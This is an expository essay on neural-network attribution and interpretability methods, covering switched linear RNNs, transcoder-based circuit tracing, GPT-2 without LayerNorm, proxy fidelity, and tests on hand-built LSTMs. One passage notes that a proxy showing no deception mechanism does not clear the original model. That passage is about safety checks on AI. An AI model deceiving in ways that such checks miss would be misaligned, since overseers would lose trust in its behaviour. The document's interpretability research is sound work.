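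An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the input switches between affine functions. Substituting the equation into itself, back to a learned initial state $h_0$, gives

$$h_t = W_{x_t} \cdots W_{x_1} h_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \big(W_{x_t} \cdots W_{x_{s+1}}\big)\, b_{x_s}$$

A final layer with weights $W_{ro}$ turns the state into logits, the scores that enter the softmax. Apart from the initial state and a constant, the logits are therefore a sum with one term for each past character:

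$$\kappa_s^t = W_{ro}\, \big(W_{x_t} \cdots W_{x_{s+1}}\big)\, b_{x_s}$$

Each term is what character $s$ added to the state, multiplied by the matrices of all later characters. This resembles the forget-gate product of an LSTM, with matrices in place of numbers between 0 and 1. But the LSTM formula omits the effect of earlier words on what later words add to the state. The switched network has no such effect, so its formula is complete.

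Foerster and colleagues illustrate the decomposition with the text "annual revenue". After "annual reve", the next letter could be "n" for "revenue" or "r" for "reverse". The terms from "reve" alone predict "r", and adding the terms from "annual" changes the prediction to "n". They also found that the average size of a term shrinks as its character gets older, at a fast exponential rate over the first ten or so characters and a slower one after that. When they kept only the most recent terms, predictions improved rapidly as the history grew to about ten characters, then levelled off.

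The terms are exact in the sense that they add up to the logits. They also correctly show the effect of deleting the beginning of a text, because each term depends only on its own character and later ones. Deleting a later character also removes its matrix, which can change the terms of the characters before it. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, "a" has matrix 1 and bias 1, and "n" has matrix −1 and bias 0. After "an" the state is −1, and the decomposition attributes −1 to "a" and 0 to "n". Without "n" the state would have been 1, so "n" changed it by −2 even though its term is 0.

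The methods disagree here because the network is linear in its state and not in its input. If $x_a$ and $x_n$ scale the matrix and bias of their characters, with 1 for full strength and 0 for nothing, the final state is $-x_a x_n$. That is a product again:

| Method | "a" | "n" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of the unrolled recurrence | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Gradient × Input | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
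| Deleting the character | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The switching matters a great deal in practice. On Text8, a corpus of Wikipedia text with 27 different characters, a linear recurrent network without switching needed 3.1 bits per character, where lower is better. A naive Bayes model, which treats the previous characters as independent clues, needed 3.3. With switching, the results came close to those of LSTMs of the same size, whose figures Foerster and colleagues took from another study:

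| Maximum number of parameters | LSTM | Input-switched network |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| 320,000 | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| 1.28 million | 1.59 | 1.58 |

So most of the network's skill comes from characters that change how it processes the rest of the text, and the decomposition assigns no separate credit to this influence.

The network did not match LSTMs as closely on harder data. When Foerster and colleagues fed it pairs of characters, it needed 3.55 bits per pair, compared with 3.4 for the LSTM. On the Billion Word Benchmark, a larger corpus with capital letters and punctuation, their best network reached 1.36 bits per character with 41 million parameters, while an LSTM with 44 million reached 1.1. This is probably partly because every token needs its own matrix. The Text8 network had 216 hidden units, so each matrix had 46,656 entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the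 matrices alone would have about 2.3 billion parameters, for a state of only 216 numbers.

### Freezing a transformer for one text

Another approach keeps the trained network and builds a copy that is almost linear for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this in *Circuit Tracing* with an 18-layer research model and the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The copy holds the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors constant and replaces the MLPs, which would otherwise remain nonlinear.

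The replacement for the MLPs is a transcoder, a network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Its hidden units, called features, usually far outnumber the MLP's neurons, but training penalises activity, so only a few are active at any one token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as the word "digital" in a certain kind of context, whereas a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already used transcoders to trace computations in language models. Its method splits the influence of one feature on another into a part that depends on the text and a part that is the same for every text.

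Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the transformer's vector at layer $\ell$ for one token, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

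JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat y^\ell$ and the true output $y^\ell$, summed over the layers, plus the penalty on activity. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

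The replacement model uses these predictions instead of the MLP outputs and computes attention as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases don't inflate the figure. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half the prompts is a doubtful guide to it, and they note that its errors can build up from layer to layer.

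For the analysis of a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model with three further changes.

- They run the original on the prompt, record its attention weights and keep them fixed. An attention head then computes $\sum_j \alpha_{tj} V x_j$ for the token at position $t$, where the weights $\alpha_{tj}$ and the matrix $V$ are constants, so its output is linear in the vectors $x_j$.
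- They fix the number by which each normalisation step divides, which leaves only linear operations in that step.
- At every token and layer, they add an error term $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$, the part of the MLP output that the transcoder missed. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, written at a company that specialises in interpretability, explains that this adjustment preserves the original MLP outputs.

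The local copy now matches every activation and logit of the original on this prompt. The input to a feature $t$, before the threshold, is also a plain sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The sources $s$ are earlier features, the word embeddings and the error terms. When $s$ is a feature, $a_s$ is its activation. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ combines all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$, including those through the frozen attention heads, so each summand is Gradient × Input with the source's activation as the input. Because the sum is linear, occlusion and IG from a zero baseline would give the same values.

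Ameisen and colleagues draw these summands as the edges of an attribution graph, which leads from the words through the features to the predicted token. The 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and the graph for this prompt has two main paths. One leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general, and the other from "Michael Jordan" to features related to basketball.

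Only the direct edges are exact in this sense. A path through several features also passes through their thresholds, which are still nonlinear. If a feature has a threshold of 1 and an input of 1.2, removing a source that contributes 0.3 switches the feature off, so its activation falls by 1.2 rather than 0.3. To rank features by their total influence on the prediction, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges, rescale each feature's inputs to sum to one, and add up the strengths of all paths. The result measures importance but no longer divides the score into positive and negative shares.

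### What freezing leaves unexplained

Attributions that are exact for a frozen copy can be wrong for the original. In the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, let $x_1$ be an attention weight and $x_2$ the content it multiplies. Freezing the weight at 2 gives the linear function $2x_2$, for which all the methods assign 6 to $x_2$ and 0 to $x_1$. But setting $x_1$ to zero in the original would remove the whole output. Freezing attention weights thus amounts to the signal-take-all rule of LRP.

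Sometimes the attention weights fully explain a prediction. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends a sentence later with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally". In small transformers, researchers have traced this behaviour to attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The attribution graph has a direct edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

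The same happened with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, which does not explain how the model picked 1945 over 1776 and 1865. Ameisen and colleagues found by hand three features that are active on correct answers, and they confirmed through interventions that these features play a crucial role. They could only conjecture how the features steer attention. They consider this problem common to many prompts and the graphs for those prompts essentially useless as a result.

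The error terms leave another gap. They depend on the words, but the transcoder can't show how, so the graph gives them no inputs, and influence can't be traced back through them to the words. For one example prompt, the share of influence that could be traced back to the words was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so it was impossible to tell which parts of the request had triggered the model's refusal.

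A graph also lists only active features, although the absence of one can determine the output. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires showing why the features for declining stayed inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which requires some idea of what to look for.

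### Does the frozen copy react like the original?

The error terms force the local copy to match the original on the chosen prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor expansion, which agrees with a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. They therefore changed activations in the original model and checked whether the effects matched the graph's predictions.

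In one case study, Haiku had to complete "36+59=". The graph has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as expected from the graph. Adding 9 to 9 would also give a last digit of 8, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, while adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92.

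They also tested individual features on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in the graph and measuring the effect on the features after it. The rank correlation between the influence according to the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. This is weaker evidence for the graph than it seems, because they kept the attention weights fixed during these tests and so couldn't detect errors that come from freezing attention. The experiment is also almost certain to confirm the direct edges, because with the weights fixed these are linear effects of one feature's output on another's input. Only the indirect effects through further features really test the graph.

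The broadest check applied the same change to the local copy and to the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes in their activations pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The sizes of the changes became inaccurate much faster than their directions, and larger transcoders made this worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original, a larger vector leads to a larger divisor, which limits how much a disturbance grows, but the copy's divisor is fixed.

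### Removing LayerNorm and retraining

Freezing a divisor is a fiction that holds for one text. One could instead train a network to work with a constant divisor on every text. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did this with GPT-2, a family of older language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. LayerNorm, the normalisation step in GPT-2, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$ and applies a fixed scale and shift:

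$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

The division is the only nonlinear operation, so Baroni and colleagues replaced $\sigma$ with a constant, its average over many tokens.

Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model beyond repair. They therefore removed one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model briefly after each removal so that it could adapt. The whole process took 300 training steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest. An additional training objective kept $\sigma$ similar across the tokens of a text, which makes a constant a better substitute. For comparison, they gave copies with LayerNorm the same number of training steps. The average loss on held-out web text, where lower is better, was:

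| Model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

A difference of 0.025 means the probability of the correct next token is about 2.5% lower on geometric average. Longer training did not close the gap.

On another corpus, the Pile, the largest model without LayerNorm had a loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median loss was almost the same for both (1.09 and 1.01), so a very small number of texts caused the high loss. When Baroni and colleagues excluded texts with tokens that never occurred in the web text used for training, the gap between the two models' losses fell to 0.025. Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket model also differed from the original mainly on unfamiliar inputs.

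Removing LayerNorm made one kind of attribution exact. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component, such as an attention head, contributes to a logit directly, not through later components. The true direct effect is a form of occlusion, measured by subtracting the head's output from the final vector, normalising again and recording the change in the logit. Direct logit attribution keeps the original divisor instead of normalising again. Suppose, for simplicity, that the final step divides a vector by its length and that the logit is the first entry of the result. The vector $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so the logit is 0.6. A head that contributed $(0, 4)$ gets an attribution of 0, since it added nothing to the first entry. But without this head the vector would be $(3, 0)$ and the logit 1, so its direct effect is −0.4.

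Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the true effect of every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 texts. In the original model, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. In the copy they retrained with LayerNorm, it was 58%. Without LayerNorm, it was necessarily 0%, because the last step is then linear and occlusion agrees with the gradient-based estimate.

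They also tested attribution patching, where the outcome was less certain. Activation patching runs the network on two prompts, one "clean" and one "corrupted", for example with different names in it. It copies one internal vector from the clean run into the corrupted run and measures how far the prediction shifts. Since each vector requires a separate run, researchers often use a gradient-based estimate, attribution patching:

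$$\Delta \approx \nabla_{v} F(x_{corr}) \cdot (v_{clean} - v_{corr})$$

Here $v$ is the internal vector, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. This is Gradient × Input with the difference between the two runs as the input. Many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for this method's errors.

Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The mean improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no clear change in either direction. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities. Attention weights, which depend on the vectors, and curved activation functions in the MLPs still lie between an internal vector and the prediction. Direct logit attribution became exact because LayerNorm was the only nonlinearity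 it had to pass through. Attributions to words have to pass through the whole network, so removing LayerNorm alone can't make them exact, and the attribution patching result gives little reason to expect even a modest gain.

### The proxy fidelity problem

Replacement models and networks without LayerNorm are both surrogates for an original network. Barez and colleagues call such surrogates proxies, and they call the question of whether a proxy works the same way as its original the proxy fidelity problem. A proxy may have mechanisms that the original lacks, and may be missing some of the original's. They are particularly worried about safety checks, because researchers who find no mechanism for deception in a proxy can't conclude that the original has none.

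Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 disables a mechanism that the original model uses. Baroni and colleagues studied three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium. Such neurons have large output weights, affect all logits about equally, and regulate the model's confidence through LayerNorm. Replacing the activation of any of the three with its average value increased the original model's loss but made no difference in the copy without LayerNorm, so studying only that copy would suggest that the neurons are useless. The copy was also overconfident, with an average prediction entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original.

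Other internal changes were less expected. In the original, the first token's vector grows to several times the length of the others, which researchers have linked to the large share of attention that many heads give this token. In the copy, the vector was similar in length to the others, but the proportion of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%. Much of the behaviour therefore remained without the long vector. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using their models as proxies for the originals.

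Transcoders can fail in the opposite way, by introducing mechanisms of their own. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many different algorithms sort a list into the same order. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy network that computes logical functions by a known mechanism. The transcoder rewrote multi-step computations as sums of single-step ones, and its explanations still matched the network's behaviour.

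For example, suppose the first layer computes $m = x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$ and the second computes $y = m \text{ AND } x_3$. A cross-layer transcoder could learn one first-layer feature that produces $m$ for the first layer's output, and another that is active when all three inputs are 1 and writes $y$ directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder then reproduces both layers perfectly on all eight inputs, but its graph connects the inputs directly to $y$ instead of going through $m$.

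Something similar may happen in real models. Using a separate transcoder for each layer, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features for the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into first-layer features. This makes the graph easier to read, and for a similar prompt the average path shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the shorter graph does not show the features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, as the graph with separate transcoders does. Nobody has established which graph is closer to the original model, since both come from proxies.

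A proxy can correctly identify which inputs mattered while misrepresenting how they affected the output. In the example with three logical inputs, setting an input to 0 has the same effect on $y$ in the network and in the transcoder, so occlusion gives the same result for both. The two differ only internally, where setting $m$ to 0 turns $y$ off in the network but leaves it on in the transcoder.

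Barez and colleagues propose interchange interventions as a remedy. A researcher takes an internal activation from one input, inserts it into the computation for another, and checks whether the proxy and the original react in the same way. In the example, the researcher would process $(1, 1, 1)$ but insert the value of $m$ from $(0, 1, 1)$, which is 0. The network's output would change to 0, while the transcoder's would stay at 1. A proxy can also be trained on this comparison, so that it learns to match the original's reactions to interventions as well as its activations. Such tests cover only the interventions that someone thinks of trying, and a large model allows far too many to try them all.

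They also suggest looking for an upper bound on how much a proxy's computations can differ from the original's when the proxy reconstructs the original's activations to a given accuracy. In the three-input example, the reconstruction error is zero on every possible input and the mechanisms still differ, so accuracy alone can't guarantee such a bound. A useful bound would need further assumptions, such as limits on which layers a feature may write to.

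## Are attributions right on networks built by hand?

Hao set the weights of his LSTMs by hand, so he knew their mechanisms in advance, which is not the case for the original model that a replacement model approximates. He checked the heatmaps from five attribution methods against those mechanisms.

Training a network on artificial data in which only certain inputs matter gives less certainty about which inputs it uses than building it by hand. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. A heatmap that highlighted only the edge would have been correct, but it would have looked like an error in the attribution method.

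Hao used three tasks, each with an expected heatmap:

- **Counting.** The network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. All letters should get scores of about the same size, with opposite signs for a and b.
- **Subsequences.** The network decides whether a string of a's, b's, c's and d's contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", where other letters may come in between. The string "acb" qualifies because of its a and b. A letter should get a score only if it belongs to such a subsequence.
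- **Bracket prediction.** The Dyck language consists of all balanced strings of round and square brackets. The network receives the beginning of such a string and names the closing bracket that has to come next, or "none" if no bracket is open. After "[([]" the answer is ")". The last unclosed bracket should get the largest score.

Four networks solve these tasks without error. One counts, two detect subsequences by different mechanisms, and one keeps a stack of open brackets.

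### Counting

With its gates held open, the counting network's single cell adds $v = \tanh(u)$ for each a and subtracts it for each b. If $x_{t,a}$ is 1 when letter $t$ is an a and 0 otherwise, and $x_{t,b}$ does the same for b, the score for "more a's" is

$$F(x) = \tanh\Big(\sum_t \tanh\big(u\,(x_{t,a} - x_{t,b})\big)\Big)$$

Hao sets $u$ to 0.5, so $v$ is 0.462. While the network processes "aaabb", the cell holds 0.462, 0.924, 1.386, 0.924 and finally 0.462. The score is $\tanh(0.462) = 0.432$. The other class has a fixed score of $v/2 = 0.231$, so the network correctly answers that there are more a's. The weights imply the following attributions:

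| Method | Each a | Each b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.432 | −0.432 | 0.432 |
| LRP (ignoring its stabilising constant) | 0.432 | −0.432 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.320 | −0.320 | 0.320 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | −0.296 | 0.703 |
| Saliency | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients (IG) and Gradient × Input give the expected pattern on every string that Hao shows for this task. Occlusion gives the b's smaller scores because the outer tanh is steep near 0 and flatter farther out. Removing an a lowers the cell from 0.462 to 0, while removing a b raises it to 0.924.

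Saliency fails because Hao sums the signed derivatives. For every letter, the derivative is 0.320 in the a-dimension and −0.320 in the b-dimension, so the sum is zero. The squared version of saliency would give every letter the same positive score, which correctly marks all of them as relevant but doesn't distinguish a from b.

LRP matches IG on "aaabb" but not on "aabbb". In "aabbb", the cell returns to zero after the first four letters, and LRP assigns the whole score to the last b and nothing to the letters before it.

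### Subsequences with counters

The counter network for subsequences has seven cells. Four count the letters. The other three count each b that has an a before it, each c that has a b or d before it, and each d that has a c before it. The score for "contains a subsequence" is the sum of these three cells' outputs. A b can enter its subsequence cell only if the input gate is open, which requires a high enough value in the cell that counts a's. An a therefore affects the score only through a gate, like the Moneybag in the experiment by Arras and colleagues.

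For "acb" the score is 0.533, and the published weights give these attributions:

| Method | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.24 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.49 | 0 | 0.04 |
| LRP | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

LRP gives nothing to the a, because Hao uses the rule that assigns all relevance to the signal. IG gives nearly everything to the a, because on the straight line from the zero baseline, the gate stays shut until the inputs reach almost 90 per cent of their final size, and most of the score appears when it opens. IG's attributions add up to the score, but both letters are necessary, so there is no obvious reason for the a to get ten times as much as the other letter.

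In "aacb", either a would be enough on its own. Occlusion therefore gives both a's zero, as it did with "awful" and "dreadful". Gradient × Input also gives both zero, because two a's push the gate far into saturation.

Hao also ran an ablation test on 100 random strings that contain a subsequence. He removed the letter with the highest score, recomputed the heatmap, and repeated this until no subsequence was left. The table shows the average percentage of each string he had to remove (lower is better), for this network and for the finite-state network that solves the same task.

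| Method | Counter network | Finite-state network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible order | 42.7 | 42.7 |

On the counter network, IG comes close to the optimum and beats occlusion, even though such tests inherently favor occlusion. Random strings contain many duplicate letters, and occlusion tends to miss a letter's contribution when another copy can produce the same result.

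This test is also cleaner than ablation tests on ordinary text, because removing a letter here still leaves a valid input. Zhang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar inputs affect such tests, using a hand-set image network that could be made to respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. They ranked attribution methods by a deletion test and by agreement with the known answer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.61 when the network responded predictably and 0.47 when it did not. When a test that inserts pixels replaced the deletion test, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.02.

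### The finite-state network

A finite-state automaton is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to the next state according to the current letter. Hao simulates one with an LSTM that has a unit for every combination of state and last letter. After each letter, exactly one unit is active. The forget gate is always shut, so the cell loses its contents at every step. Only the previous output carries information forward, by controlling which input gates open next.

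All letters except the last therefore act only through gates. These gates are saturated, so almost no gradient passes through them, and LRP assigns gates no relevance. In "acb", saliency, Gradient × Input and LRP highlight only the b. In the ablation test, these methods remove letters one at a time from the end of the string until almost none remain, which explains why they do no better than random removal. The IG heatmaps show no obvious pattern.

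Occlusion also looks wrong on "acb", because it highlights the c. This is partly due to the zero vector. In the counter network, a zero vector leaves every counter unchanged, so zeroing a letter has the same effect as deleting it. In the finite-state network, a zero vector leaves the memory empty, as it is at the start of the string. Zeroing the c therefore erases the a from memory, and the b alone does not qualify. Occlusion correctly measures the effect of zeroing the c, but deleting the c would leave "ab", which still qualifies.

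Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence on the baseline. Their 17-layer image network counts pixels of certain colours against a dark grey background. IG and occlusion passed their test when the baseline was that grey (20 in each colour channel) and failed when it was black (0 in each channel). They could choose the right baseline only because they had designed the network.

Hao derives the expected heatmap from the task, so it is the same for both subsequence networks. If an attribution should instead describe the mechanism, a finite-state network's heatmap could reasonably give some credit to the c in "acb", because the unit that is active after the c carries the memory of the a to the next step. A heatmap that gives the a no credit is wrong by either standard. Replacing the a with a c yields "ccb", which the network rejects, so the a matters to both the task and the mechanism.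 For someone who wants to know which letters the answer depends on, deletion is the natural standard, and the ablation test applies it without an expected heatmap.

### The stack network

The bracket network stores its open brackets in order, with 1 for "(" and −1 for "[". For a stack with room for $k$ brackets it uses $2k + 1$ units: $k$ for the brackets, $k$ for the height of the stack and one that is on when the stack is empty. A separate unit among the first $k$ holds the top bracket, and its new content is $\tanh(m q_t)$, where $m$ is a large constant and

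$$q_t = 2^k \alpha_t + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} 2^{j-1} h_j$$

The number $\alpha_t$ is 1 if the current symbol is "(", −1 if it is "[" and 0 if it is a closing bracket. The $h_j$ are the outputs of the units for the brackets below the top. The powers of two ensure that the current symbol determines the sign of $q_t$ if it is an opening bracket, and that the highest remaining bracket determines it otherwise. Multiplying by $m$ drives the tanh to 1 or −1.

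Saliency, Gradient × Input and IG returned only zeros on this network, but LRP highlighted the matching bracket. When that bracket wasn't the last symbol, LRP also gave the other open brackets scores that shrank with their depth, reflecting the powers of two. Occlusion found the matching bracket in only some strings.

The zeros are a real failure of saliency and Gradient × Input, because the derivative vanishes at the actual input. The zeros for IG can't be right, because the score for ")" is 0 when all inputs are zero and about 0.76 for a string that requires ")". By completeness, the exact IG attributions for such a string sum to about 0.76, so some must be nonzero. The numerical sum must have missed the part of the line where the score changes. For the one-symbol string "(", with a stack of size 4 and $m = 50$ (the value in the counter networks), the top unit receives $\tanh(800\alpha)$,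 which reaches 0.99 when $\alpha$ is only 0.0033. A sum over a hundred evenly spaced points, starting at $\alpha = 0.01$, would miss this rise entirely.

Hao gives neither the number of points nor the completeness error. The same problem may have contributed to IG's erratic heatmaps and poor ablation test result on the finite-state network.

### The saturation tests

Hao varied the saturation of the counter network for subsequences by changing $u$, the factor that multiplies the input before the tanh. At $u = 8$, the Gradient × Input heatmap for the string "accb" was blank. IG still gave non-zero scores at $u = 64$, but its heatmaps for $u = 8$, 16 and 64 looked different, even though the amounts $v$ that these networks add per letter differ by less than 0.001. Hao concludes that IG does not fulfil the idea behind implementation invariance in practice.

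The weights suggest a simpler explanation. The factor $u$ appears only where it multiplies the input, so all these networks have the form $F_u(x) = \Phi(u x)$ with the same function $\Phi$. Substituting $s = u\alpha$ into the definition of IG with a zero baseline gives

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = x_i \int_0^u \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_i}(s x)\, ds$$

Increasing $u$ only extends the integral, and because every tanh is flat beyond $s = 8$, the extension adds less than a millionth. The exact attributions for $u = 8$, 16 and 64 are therefore nearly identical, about 0.50 for the a and 0.27 for the b. Differences between the heatmaps must come from the numerical sum. At $u = 64$, fifty evenly spaced points skip the short stretch in which the gate opens, so the sum assigns nothing to the a and 0.19 to the b, a quarter of the correct total. An ordinary number of points can thus produce a convincing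 but wrong heatmap, and checking the completeness error would have revealed the problem here.

LRP's blank scores in the counting task have a numerical cause too. Hao controlled how far the gates open through a constant $m$, with a gate value of $\sigma(m)$, and tested LRP on 1,000 strings that contain a prefix with equally many a's and b's:

| $m$ | Gate value | Accuracy | Strings where LRP gives the prefix nothing |
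|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 0.999 | 100% | 22.0% |
| 8 | 1.000 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | 1.000 | 100% | 99.8% |

If the cell holds $c$ after the prefix, the ε-rule multiplies the relevance of everything in the prefix by $c / (c + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ has magnitude 0.001. The prefix keeps 91 per cent of its relevance when $c = 0.01$ and 1 per cent when $c = 0.00001$. Gates that are slightly less than fully open prevent the additions and subtractions from cancelling exactly, so some relevance survives.

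### Do trained LSTMs resemble these networks?

Training is unlikely to produce gates as saturated as those of the counter networks, where the derivative is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. This is a fair objection to results that depend on such saturation, such as LRP's blank prefixes, which become rare at $m = 6$ even though the network still gets 99.8% of the strings right.

Other failures need much less saturation. In the counter network for subsequences, the gate that lets the b through receives an input of only 4 on "acb", because the cell for a's is barely above the threshold. This is why Gradient × Input could give the a 0.24. Raising $u$ from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the gate's input to 8 and lowers the a's score to 0.004, though the network does the same job. An input of 8 is plausible in a trained network. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024), a study of recurrent networks on formal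 languages, reports that the hidden states of LSTMs trained on strings of the form "aaabbb" saturate faster than the count requires. Saturation helps because it keeps the gates steady and the count consistent.

There is also good evidence that trained LSTMs count. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) trained LSTMs on the same kind of string and on strings like "aaabbbccc", and found memory cells that act as slightly imprecise counters. GRUs trained on the same data had no clear counters. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) proves that LSTMs whose weights are fully saturated can recognise only languages that a machine with counters can recognise. Outside formal languages, *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (2018) trained an LSTM to recall the middle word of a 300-word text and found units that behaved like counters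 up to that word. The cell state as a whole predicted the current position with an $R^2$ of 0.998.

This evidence suggests that trained LSTMs can work like the counter networks, on which the attribution methods did best, but it gives little reason to think they work like the other two. The finite-state network discards its cell contents at every step, so it doesn't use the memory that distinguishes an LSTM from a plain recurrent network, and none of these studies found trained LSTMs working that way. As for the stack network, *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) found that trained LSTMs handled one type of bracket by counting but failed on the Dyck language with two types, where they seemed to attempt a complicated form of counting. The worst failures in Hao's experiments therefore come from the mechanisms least likely to occur in a trained LSTM.

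Results on hand-built networks can still count against a general claim because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, one counterexample refutes the claim that a method is faithful for every model in a class. Hao concludes from the contrast between his networks that nobody knows whether a given method suits a trained network, since the mechanism it has learned is unknown. This conclusion requires only that an unsuitable mechanism be possible, so it holds even if hand-built networks are unrealistic, but it doesn't establish how often such mechanisms occur.

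Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tried a compromise they call a grey box. They trained small LSTMs to 100% accuracy on formal languages, arguing that a perfect network has to follow the grammar. One of these languages was the Dyck language with two types of bracket, limited to 20 symbols and four levels of nesting. They tested whether methods that score pairs of symbols, rather than single symbols, gave matching brackets the highest scores. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. Integrated Hessians, a version of IG for pairs, scored 0.59 with a zero baseline. With a baseline that swapped each bracket for the other type, it scored 0.84, and three other methods scored 1.00 or just below.

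The zero baseline did better on RoBERTa, a language model that Jumelet and Zuidema used to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. Its attributions there were among those that best matched the sentences' grammatical structure. Either the results on small networks did not carry over, or RoBERTa relies less on that structure than expected. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem and regard it as unsolved.

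### Compiled transformers

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that translates programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights, so no one has to set them by hand. It turns operations on single tokens into MLPs, and operations that move information between tokens into attention heads. One example program computes the fraction of x's among the tokens so far. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing gradient-based attribution on such networks, but later studies have mainly tested methods for finding internal components, and attribution to input tokens seems to have received little attention.

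Such a test would also need a clear standard for a correct attribution. In the input "xacx", the fraction of x's is one half. Replacing the a with another c doesn't change the fraction, but deleting the a raises it to two thirds. Even when every weight is known, whether the a should get any credit depends on which change the attribution is meant to predict.

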